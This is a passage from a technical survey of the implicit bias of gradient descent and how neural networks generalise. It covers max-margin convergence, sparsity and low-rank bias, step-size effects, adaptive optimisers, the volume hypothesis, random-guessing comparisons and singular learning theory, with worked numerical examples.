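Classification networks usually train on the logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy. For a linear model with weights $w$, input $x$ and label $y=\pm1$, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. This is never zero, so once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and there is no final solution whose norm could be smallest. However, the classifier's answers depend only on the direction of the weights, since doubling them all changes none of its answers.

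Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the maximum margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example. Suppose there are two "yes" examples at $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$, and two "no" examples at $(-0.5,-1.5)$ and $(-1.5,-0.5)$. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right, with a margin of 0.5. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally also gets all four right, but its margin is about 1.41, the largest possible.

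The reason lies in the loss's exponential tail. Suppose the weights are currently $(10,0)$. The example at $(0.5,1.5)$ then has a loss of about $e^{-5}$, and the one at $(1.5,0.5)$ about $e^{-15}$, so the closer example contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient. It pushes the weights in the direction $(0.5,1.5)$, which raises the second weight faster than the first. The direction goes on turning until the closest examples on each side balance. Formally, after $t$ steps

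$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge1\text{ for every }n,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The theorem requires data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. The starting weights don't matter, unlike in the case of squared loss.

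Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. For almost all data sets, the distance falls as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. However, training may not need to run that long. Vardi's survey cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that the margin becomes large on most of the data much earlier, which is enough for good generalisation.

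Soudry and colleagues saw the same slow improvement when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

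The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Anyone watching only the loss would have diagnosed overfitting and stopped training. The loss rises because the growing weights make the network more confident about everything, including its mistakes. An example with $y\,w\cdot x=-1$ has a loss of 1.31, and tripling the weights raises it to 3.05 without changing the predicted class. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on how the network will be used. After 4,000 passes it is better at picking the most likely class, but its probabilities are probably less reliable.

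### Networks with several layers

The theorem for linear classifiers does not cover that convolutional network. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, came closer. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output $\Phi$ by a fixed power of $c$:

$$\Phi(c\,\theta;x)=c^L\,\Phi(\theta;x).$$

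Rectifier networks without constant terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the output by 8. As in the linear case, the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the answers, so Lyu and Li studied the normalised margin, $\min_n y_n\Phi(\theta;x_n)/\|\theta\|^L$.

Lyu and Li assumed that training had already reached a loss low enough to guarantee that the network classified every training example correctly. From then on, a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin, known as the KKT conditions. This is a weaker conclusion than in the linear case, because a point that satisfies these conditions may be only a local maximum or a saddle point. They say it is easy to construct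 examples in which gradient descent does not find the largest margin.

Their result for gradient descent with finite steps also needs a smooth network, which excludes rectifiers. For rectifiers they had to assume gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. In their experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, even in a network with constant terms, which the theorem does not cover. Networks with the shortcut connections of Kaiming He and colleagues are not homogeneous either, and Vardi wrote in 2022 that their implicit bias was not well understood.

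A wide margin in weight space does not guarantee good predictions. Vardi notes that networks have generalisation bounds based on margins, but it is unclear whether these are tight enough to explain why networks succeed with realistic amounts of data.

### Sparse weights and low rank

The way a network represents a function can change which solution training finds, even when the set of possible functions stays the same. In one kind of diagonal linear network, each weight of a linear model is a difference of squares, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, and training adjusts $u$ and $v$. This network can compute the same functions as an ordinary linear model. If every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, the network starts with $w=0$, like a linear model initialized at zero.

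In the earlier example, with input $(1,2)$ and target 5, gradient flow changes $u_i$ at the rate $2(5-w\cdot x)\,x_i\,u_i$. This rate is proportional to $u_i$, so growth is exponential, and the second weight has twice the growth rate of the first. From a large start, $\alpha=10$, neither has to grow much, and the network ends at about $(1,2)$, as the ordinary model does. From $\alpha=0.01$, the second weight produces nearly all of the output before the first has grown much, and the network ends at about $(0.016,2.49)$. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the solution tends to $(0,2.5)$, which has the smallest sum of absolute values of any exact fit.

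Solutions of this kind are usually sparse, with most weights at or near zero, which suits tasks in which only a few inputs matter. But the large weights don't always fall on the right inputs. If the true solution is $(5,0)$, which is also sparse, this network puts all its weight on the wrong input.

Most proofs about these networks assumed gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extended them to finite steps and random batches, for any number of layers. The final solution is still related to a weighted sum of absolute values, with a disturbance that depends on the whole course of training and vanishes as the steps get smaller. Earlier extensions required exponentially small steps.

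Matrices behave similarly. Suppose we know three entries of a table and want the fourth:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&?\end{pmatrix}$$

Filling in 0 gives the smallest sum of squares. Filling in 4 makes the second row twice the first, so the table has rank 1, which means a single pattern explains all of it. If a model stores the table directly, gradient descent never updates the missing entry, so it stays at 0 if it starts there. But if the model is a product of two matrices, $W_2W_1$, whose weights start very small, the strongest pattern grows exponentially and gets ahead of the others, much as the second weight did above. One pattern is enough to fit the three known entries, so the missing entry ends up close to 4.

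Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on such products minimises the nuclear norm, which measures a matrix's total size by adding up the strengths of its separate patterns. In this table, minimising it would put 1 in the blank. Later theorists refuted the conjecture, and Vardi reports evidence that gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start instead searches greedily for low rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also argues that rank describes the bias better than any norm, and extends the argument to certain non-linear networks.

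Ordinary rectifier networks are harder to analyse. With squared loss, gradient flow on two-layer rectifier networks does not in general favour low-rank weight matrices, even for small data sets. For a single rectifier, theorists have proved that no informative penalty on the weights exactly describes which solution gradient flow reaches, although the norm of that solution is at most twice the smallest possible. Vardi concludes that in regression "we do not understand even extremely simple models" once they are non-linear.

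### The effect of step size

People train with finite steps, and those have a bias of their own. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed that gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ closely follows gradient flow on a different loss:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The extra term corrects for the difference between gradient descent's straight step and the curved path of gradient flow. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow on $L$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$ plus smaller terms, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, while gradient descent moves them by only $-\eta\nabla L$. The extra term's gradient is $\tfrac{\eta}{2}H\nabla L$, so adding it to the flow cancels the $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$ term. For the loss $\tfrac12w^2$, starting at $w=1$ with $\eta=0.1$, gradient descent goes to 0.9, flow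 on the original loss to 0.9048, and flow on the modified loss to 0.9003.

So gradient descent acts as if it penalized steep regions, more strongly at larger step sizes. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not favor one exact fit over another. But it can change the path training takes, and therefore which exact fit training reaches. In the linear example it makes no difference, because the path stays on multiples of $(1,2)$ at any step size.

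Large steps also rule out some solutions. Near a minimum with curvature $\kappa$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\kappa$, so the distance shrinks only if $\kappa<2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance by $-0.9$ and the weights settle at the minimum, but at 21 the factor is $-1.1$ and the weights move away from it.

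In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several architectures with full-batch gradient descent and found that the largest curvature rose until it reached this limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovered there. They called this the edge of stability. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. Standard theory doesn't cover training in this state, because it assumes a curvature below the limit.

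Whether this helps generalisation is less clear. Consider a network with one input and two weights that computes $w_1w_2x$, trained to output 1 when $x=1$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same function. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the largest curvature is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. A step size of 0.1 excludes the second pair, but this has no effect on predictions. In other models, the limit on curvature does affect the function. Vardi describes results in which large steps favour smoother functions in small rectifier networks with a single input, and sparse weights in diagonal linear networks.

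Small batches also seem to lead to flatter solutions. Johannsen reports that the largest curvature was 11.8 times as high at large-batch solutions as at small-batch ones, and test error was 1.61 percentage points higher. This correlation comes from small experiments, and it doesn't hold generally, since Fan and colleagues report sharp solutions that predicted better than flatter ones.

### Smooth patterns first

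The order in which a network learns patterns also affects which solution it ends up with, because training always stops at some point. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues (2019) trained rectifier networks to reproduce a sum of waves with different frequencies. The networks learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes, a tendency called spectral bias.

Theorists best understand how gradient descent chooses among solutions in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, so its error splits into separate components. Each step of gradient descent multiplies component $k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. $\lambda_k$ is usually large for smooth patterns and small for rapidly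 varying ones. Ronen Basri and colleagues (2019) calculated that for inputs spread evenly around a circle, the time needed to learn a wave grows roughly as the square of its frequency. A wave with ten cycles therefore takes about a hundred times as long to learn as a wave with one.

This offers a mechanism for why networks fitted the broad pattern before the noise in experiments by Caruana and colleagues in 2000 and Arpit and colleagues in 2017. Wrong labels make the target change abruptly between similar inputs, and abrupt changes need high frequencies. But real networks also learn new features, which the fixed-feature analysis leaves out.

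### Other optimisers reach other solutions

Adam and similar optimisers are called adaptive because they divide each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, showed the effect of this division in a linear model. In the example with input $(1,2)$, the gradient on the second weight is always twice that on the first, and the division removes the difference. Both weights therefore grow equally and end at $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$, the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible.

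| Training from $w=0$ | Final weights | What it minimises | Prediction for $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(1,2)$ | Sum of squares | 0 |
| Diagonal network, tiny start | $(0,2.5)$ | Sum of absolute values | $-2.5$ |
| Adaptive methods | $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$ | Largest weight | 1.67 |

All three fit the data perfectly, but that doesn't make any of them right. If the correct weights are $(5,0)$, all three give predictions far from the correct value of 10.

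Wilson and colleagues then built a classification problem in which the difference makes adaptive methods fail on new examples. The first feature of each example equals its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The next two are always 1, and each remaining feature occurs in only one example. If most training labels are positive, adaptive methods give the first three features the same positive weight $\tau$. A new negative example then scores $\tau(-1+1+1)=\tau$, which is positive, so the classifier labels every new example positive. This is little better than guessing if the classes are nearly equal in size. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, gradient descent gives the first feature a weight of about 0.97 and each constant feature about 0.01, and makes no mistakes.

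They designed that problem to be extreme. In their experiments on four image and language tasks, adaptive methods also generalised worse than SGD, sometimes despite a lower training loss, but the gap was much smaller. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) concludes more broadly that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change the bias. But for linear classifiers, adding momentum or using random batches does not change the direction that gradient descent approaches.

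The newest optimisers have revived the question of which solution training reaches. Muon evens out the strength of each update, so a pattern of strength 10 in the gradient and one of strength 0.1 both get strength 1. The appeal is that the network can learn weak patterns alongside strong ones. Braun and colleagues describe work by Dragutinović and colleagues (2026) on a two-layer linear model, in which this kind of update suppresses gradient descent's tendency to learn simple patterns one after another.

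In simulations by Braun and colleagues, either optimiser could come out ahead depending on how the private features lined up, which suggests that the final solution changes as well. Their theorems explain part of the reason. If the private features of different examples are exactly at right angles, each update of idealised Muon adds the same amount of every private feature, so their total grows without limit while the weight on the shared signal stays bounded. The direction of the weights eventually contains only private features, and the classifier is close to guessing. Random features are only nearly at right angles, and their tiny overlaps leave a small amount of signal in the final direction, enough for the test error to fall exponentially with the number of examples. These results concern a linear model and an idealised optimiser, so they show that the choice of optimiser can matter,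 but not which is better for a large network.

### From small models to real networks

Theorists often concede that their models are far from practice. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, for example, call diagonal networks "toy models". This gap matters because a conclusion about a linear model can fail in a network. In a linear model, gradient descent and conjugate gradient reach the same minimum-norm solution, but when Caruana and colleagues switched their networks from gradient descent to conjugate gradient, the networks began to overfit.

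Many of the theorems also describe a limit that real training never reaches. In classification, for example, the starting weights don't affect the final direction of the weights in that limit, but they can matter a great deal if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$.

*Position* (2026) defends simple models on the grounds that they can supply predictions to test in complicated networks. Margin theory predicts that the normalised margin keeps growing after the training error reaches zero, and Lyu and Li observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such a test supports the claim that the bias exists in real networks, but it doesn't show that the bias is why they generalise. Showing that would require changing the bias while keeping everything else the same.

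*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures the bias more directly. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the two gradients cancel. If training stops where the loss gradient is not zero, we can look for a penalty that would have balanced it. Suppose a model has one weight and the loss $\tfrac12(w-5)^2$, and training stops early at $w=4$. The loss gradient there is $-1$. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ has gradient $4\lambda$ at that point, so $\lambda=0.25$ balances it. Training to completion with that penalty would also have ended at 4.

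The method passed several checks. It recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to rectifier networks, as long as the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. Finally, it recovered Barrett and Dherin's step-size penalty by comparing actual steps with gradient flow.

The next experiments examined dropout in networks trained on MNIST. In linear models, dropout acts much like a penalty on squared weights. In these networks, the best-fitting penalty of that kind explained only a small part of the gradient that remained at the end of training. Networks retrained with the estimated penalty instead of dropout did not match the test performance of the originals. A simple norm therefore fails to summarise the effect of dropout even in small networks, and it is unlikely to summarise everything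 that training does in large ones. The method is also limited because it works best for parts of training that an experimenter can remove. An experimenter cannot repeat a gradient descent run with only the gradient descent removed, although people have tried training networks by other means that don't use gradients.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues tested how heavily networks rely on the simplest feature available. In one data set, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks classified new images of the same kind almost perfectly. Accuracy fell to about chance when Shah and colleagues randomised the digits but hardly changed when they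 randomised the photographs, so the networks had relied almost entirely on the digits.

Vardi suggests that implicit bias may also help explain adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image alters a network's answer, because gradient methods tend to find fragile networks even when robust ones exist.

Shah and colleagues also built data sets in which the simple feature was less reliable than the complex one. The networks still relied on the simple feature, so their predictions were less accurate than the training data allowed, even on new examples from the same source.

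## 2018–2026: does the bias come from the optimiser or the network?

The preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues found may not come from gradient descent. Before training starts, some functions already correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. If most of the settings that fit a real training set also predict well on new data, almost any method of finding one would work, and the main advantage of gradient descent would be its speed. Researchers call this idea the volume hypothesis.

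### Counting settings of the weights

In step 4 of the counting argument, training picks at random among the functions that fit the data. The volume hypothesis keeps the random pick but makes it a pick among settings of the weights. This can reverse the conclusion, because functions that predict badly may be very numerous and still account for few settings. (People have since used the same kind of count to argue about which goals an AI system would acquire.)

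A function's share of weight space is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it:

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb 1[\mathcal M(\theta)=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the parameter-function map, $\mathcal M(\theta)$ is the function the network computes with weights $\theta$, and $p$ is the distribution the weights are drawn from, usually the one used to initialise them.

The shares are easy to work out for a single unit with two inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, that answers yes when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn evenly from $-1$ to $1$, then half the time one of them is larger in size than the other two put together, so it alone determines the answer. The unit then computes one of six functions, each with a share of $\tfrac1{12}$: always yes, always no, or a copy or reversal of one input. The other half of the time, it computes one of eight functions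 similar to "and" or "or", each with a share of $\tfrac1{16}$. The remaining two of the 16 possible functions, which test whether the inputs are equal or different, never appear.

If we discard every weight setting that gets a training example wrong, the remaining functions keep their relative shares. Suppose we know the answers for three of the four input combinations, and each equals the first input. Two functions still fit, one that copies the first input and one similar to "and" or "or". Picking at random among the weight settings that fit gives the copying function with probability $\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/16}=\frac47$, or 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if we picked at random between the two functions.

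That is a mild bias. The 7-input network from the first section needs a much stronger one, because very few of the functions that fit its training data predict well.

### An upper limit for complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that networks do have such a bias, using a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

$\tilde K(f)$ estimates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. No program can compute this length exactly. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a=1$, a function whose description is 100 bits longer has an upper limit about $10^{30}$ times lower.

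The bound follows from a counting argument. At most 1,000 functions can each have a share of one in a thousand or more. Anyone who knows the network can list them, so a number from 1 to 1,000, or about ten bits, is enough to identify any of them. A function with a share that large must therefore have a short description if the network itself is easy to describe.

The bound doesn't prove that networks are biased, because it would still hold if every function had the same tiny share. It also allows a simple function to have a small share. The bound depends on a computable approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, and this approximation fails for functions that look random but can be generated by a short program, such as the digits of $\pi$. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the approximation the least understood of the bound's conditions.

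So they measured the bias. They drew up to 10 billion settings of the weights for their 7-input network with two hidden layers and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most common function had a share close to

$$\frac{1}{r\ln(2^{128})}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r},$$

so the most common one came up about once in 89 draws. With equal shares, it would have come up once in $3\times10^{38}$. The common functions were all simple by a measure based on how well a compression method can shorten a function's list of 128 labels. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the shares range over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws cannot reveal a function with a share of one in $10^{20}$.

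They found a similar relation between share and simplicity in a four-layer convolutional network's labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they drew only 250 settings and had to approximate the shares.

### Weakening the bias and keeping the optimiser

These measurements show that random weights tend to produce simple functions, but networks might generalise for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their Boolean study, found that they could weaken this bias in tanh networks by increasing the scale of the random weights. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs from 1,000 random starts, using a version of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network gets wrong.

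With weights at the usual scale, the networks typically learned functions simpler than the target. With weights eight times larger, they typically learned functions more complex than the target, and predicted much worse when the target was simple. The networks with larger weights overfitted, although the optimiser and the number of weights were the same.

Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, and a bias has to offset that growth to keep complex functions from dominating. Suppose each function of complexity $K$ has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, so their total probability is proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. With $a=1$, the total is the same at every level of complexity. With $a=0.8$, a particular function of complexity 20 is $2^{64}$ times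 more likely than a particular one of complexity 100, yet functions of complexity 100 are together 65,536 times more likely than those of complexity 20. The networks with the usual scale were close to $a=1$.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 inputs and discarded any function above a set complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond what the target needed, the random learner's error grew steadily, as capacity theory predicts. The standard network's error hardly changed, because the network rarely used the extra complexity.

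The experiment doesn't completely separate the network from the optimiser, because the scale of the random weights determines both each function's share and where gradient descent starts. It is still good evidence that a network needs a strong bias, and that this training method could not supply one when the starting weights did not.

### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by estimating how often each method finds each function. The main task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated each possible labelling of the test images as a function, so about $10^{30}$ functions fit the training data. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They repeated the training a million times,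 stopping each run once the network had fitted every training image, and counted how often each function appeared.

Because they could not keep drawing random weights until enough of them fitted 10,000 images, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the exact distribution of outputs for a randomly weighted network of infinite width. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million samples.

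The two methods found mostly the same functions. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each method's results, and the probability of each function under one method was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. Functions that both methods found made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs. The methods also agreed, though less closely in some cases, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for Adam and three other optimisers.

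| Task | Training examples | Error after training | Error from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (SGD) | 10,000 | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere (Adam) | 301 | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Odd or even digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 10,000 | 13.4% | 5.80% |

On clean data, random sampling did about as well as training. With randomised labels, training made more than twice as many errors. The functions that both methods found with these labels accounted for only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks, and the other functions each had a small share.

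Mingard and colleagues suggest a reason for both results. The chance that gradient descent reaches a function depends on how many starting points lead to it, and that number probably rises with the function's share of weight space, meaning the fraction of weight settings that produce it. When shares differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, they outweigh every other influence on which function training reaches. No simple function fits wrong labels, so the shares of the functions that do fit are more even and the details of training matter more. Good predictions on clean data may therefore come mostly from the network, while some of the overfitting on noisy data may come from the optimiser.

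How much the optimiser matters also depends on the question. With Adam on the clean digits, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and a fourfold larger step size then lowered it to 2.14. These differences are small compared with the 50 per cent error of guessing, but someone using the network would get more than twice as many mistakes at 2.67 per cent as at 1.13. Mingard and colleagues want to explain why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and treat improvements from tuning the optimiser as a separate question.

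One weakness of this comparison is that nobody sampled the weights of the trained network, which had a width of 1,024 rather than infinite width. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Wenzel and others that found larger differences between trained and sampled networks when the sampling used finite networks. The agreement also depends on the scale of the random weights. In an earlier test with the 7-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement at one scale and a much worse match at a smaller one.

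### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by searching for the weights of finite networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess-and-check, draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network gets every training example right. Because it doesn't move through weight space, it cannot be biased towards flat regions or small weights in the way gradient descent might be. Yet they found that, with few training examples, methods without gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

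This is strong evidence against the claim that networks always need gradient descent to generalise. It comes from very small training sets because guessing takes so many attempts. If each guess had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no example right, independently of the others, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses on average, and fitting 50 would take about $10^{15}$.

Huang and colleagues had tested more realistic networks in 2019, training a 13-layer convolutional network with 11 methods that use gradients and two that don't. The methods differed in accuracy, but all generalised far better than a linear model. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the implicit regularisation comes from the shape of the loss. However, all 13 methods improved the weights step by step, so they could have shared a bias that random guessing lacks.

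### Width and depth

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein repeated the comparison while varying the size of the network. They compared randomly drawn networks that fit a small training set with networks trained by SGD on the same data. Making the networks wider improved the predictions of the trained networks but not those of the random ones, so they credited the benefit of width to SGD. Making the networks deeper worsened the predictions of both kinds similarly, so they attributed that effect to the architecture.

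Their result about width is a problem for the volume hypothesis. Wide networks predict better than narrow ones, which is one of the main facts to explain, and on this evidence choosing randomly among weights that fit the training data doesn't produce that improvement.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves two theorems about matrix factorisation, the problem of filling in a table with a product of matrices. The first is that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, which makes it provably inferior to gradient descent in this setting. The second is that guess-and-check generalises better as more matrices are multiplied together.

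The two-by-two table from the previous section shows how width can do this. Its known entries are 1, 2 and 2, and it has rank 1 if the missing entry is 4. If the product $W_2W_1$ has width 1, each entry is a row number times a column number, so any weights that fit the three known entries give exactly 4. With width 1,000, each entry is a sum of 1,000 random products. By the central limit theorem, the four entries then behave almost like independent random numbers, so knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth. Guess-and-check would fill in a random number centred on zero, while gradient descent from very small initial weights would still end up near 4.

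Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random matrices together, one direction grows faster than all the others, so the product gets close to rank 1. Random guessing therefore favours low rank in deep products, even without gradient descent. This bias is useful if the true table has low rank, but poor if it has many separate patterns. Peleg and Hein's random networks got worse with depth on a different kind of task, so the two results don't contradict each other.

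### A guarantee for random networks

If a small network can compute the right function, then a large network with weights chosen at random from those that fit the training data will provably predict well, given enough data. Buzaglo and colleagues published a proof in 2024 for weights that can take only $q$ different values.

Suppose a small network with $w$ units in each layer computes the right function. A large network with $W$ units in each of $D$ layers can do the same if $w$ units in every layer copy the small network and ignore the other units. This fixes about $wW$ weights in each layer, or $wWD$ altogether, and leaves the rest of the roughly $W^2D$ weights free to take any value. The right function's share is therefore at least $q^{-wWD}$. A setting that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new inputs has a chance below $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of fitting $n$ random examples, so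 on average the bad settings that fit have a total share below $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Good settings outnumber bad ones once $\epsilon n$ is larger than $wWD\ln q$, so the error is at most about

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{wWD\,\ln q}{n}.$$

For example, let $w=10$, $W=1{,}000$, $D=10$ and $q=256$. The copy fixes only 100,000 of about 10 million weights. The formula then requires about 5.5 million examples for 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 550 million if we had to fix all the weights. The guarantee depends mostly on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, though a wider network still needs more examples.

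The proof fails for continuous weights, because a randomly drawn weight has zero probability of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to this case by letting each weight in the copy vary slightly. The small network must then tolerate small disturbances in every layer, which in general makes the bound larger by a factor of about $d$, the small network's depth.

Madhow and Wang also allowed wrong labels. If $m$ of the $n$ labels are wrong and the network fits them all, the error is at most of order $W(wD+m)d/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof adds a small component to the small network, which produces a narrow spike at each wrong label and leaves the function unchanged elsewhere. The guarantee is weak for wide networks. With a width of 100 and 1 per cent of labels wrong, $Wm/n$ is already 1, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because an error rate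 can't exceed 1.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

For networks too large to train by guessing weights, researchers can estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network where networks behave in nearly the same way. One method is to move away from the trained weights in random directions and measure how far each direction goes before the behaviour changes noticeably. With $d$ weights, a direction that allows a distance $r$ contributes to the estimated volume in proportion to $r^d$.

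The volume is hard to estimate because distance is raised to the power $d$. With 1,000 weights, suppose one direction in a million allows twice the distance of the others. That rare direction adds about $2^{1000}/10^6$, or $10^{295}$, times as much volume as all the rest, but a sample of a few thousand directions would probably miss it and give far too low an estimate. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose improved the estimate by using gradient information that common optimisers already store to target directions likely to add the most volume.

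Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume was smaller around networks that had overfitted and generalised badly, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for poisoned networks. It also shrank as language models trained, as expected if a more capable model is a more complex function. They describe their results as consistent with the volume hypothesis. But the estimate covers only the region around one setting, while a function's share also includes every other region where the network computes the same function. For example, rearranging the 40 units of a hidden layer gives up to $40!$, or about $8\times10^{47}$, settings with the same function. A large volume also doesn't show that gradient descent reached the region because of its size.

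### Degenerate solutions

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the volume of low-loss weight settings when many settings compute the same function. Textbook statistics assumes that any change in the weights near the best setting changes the function, which is often untrue of networks. Under that assumption, the loss rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl, and the volume of settings with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\epsilon^{d/2}$ in a model with $d$ weights.

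Suppose a network computes $w_1w_2x$ and the correct output is always zero. With the loss $(w_1w_2)^2$, every setting with $w_1=0$ or $w_2=0$ has zero loss, so the best settings form a cross. Among settings with both weights between $-1$ and $1$, 0.79 per cent have a loss below one millionth. For the bowl-shaped loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the share is 0.000079 per cent, about 10,000 times smaller.

In general the volume near the minimum behaves as

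$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

Watanabe proved that $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, also determines how well the model generalises. Suppose we average the predictions of all settings, weighted by how well they fit $n$ examples, and measure error by the log-probability of the right answer. The expected error then exceeds the best achievable by about $\lambda/n$. For the bowl, $\lambda=d/2=1$, while for the cross $\lambda=\tfrac12$, so the model with the cross generalises as if it had one weight instead of two.

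A forum post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, concludes that "overparametrized" models are not really overparameterised, and that broad basins only partly explain generalisation. The cross illustrates the second point, because the curvature at its centre is zero in every direction. A curvature-based measure of flatness would assign the centre infinite volume, while $\lambda$ still gives a sensible answer. However, the theorem applies to an average over all weights as the data grow without limit, whereas training usually gives a single setting. The theorem doesn't show whether SGD favours settings with a low $\lambda$.

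### Wilson's soft preferences

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues, in the 2025 paper whose penalised polynomials appeared in the first section, that none of this behaviour is peculiar to deep learning. A modeller can prevent overfitting by forbidding complicated functions, or by allowing every function but preferring simpler ones when they fit equally well. Wilson calls the second approach a soft inductive bias. He says it explains benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models, all of which also occur in much simpler models.

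An old theorem shows why such a preference can be enough. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function $f$ a weight $P(f)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

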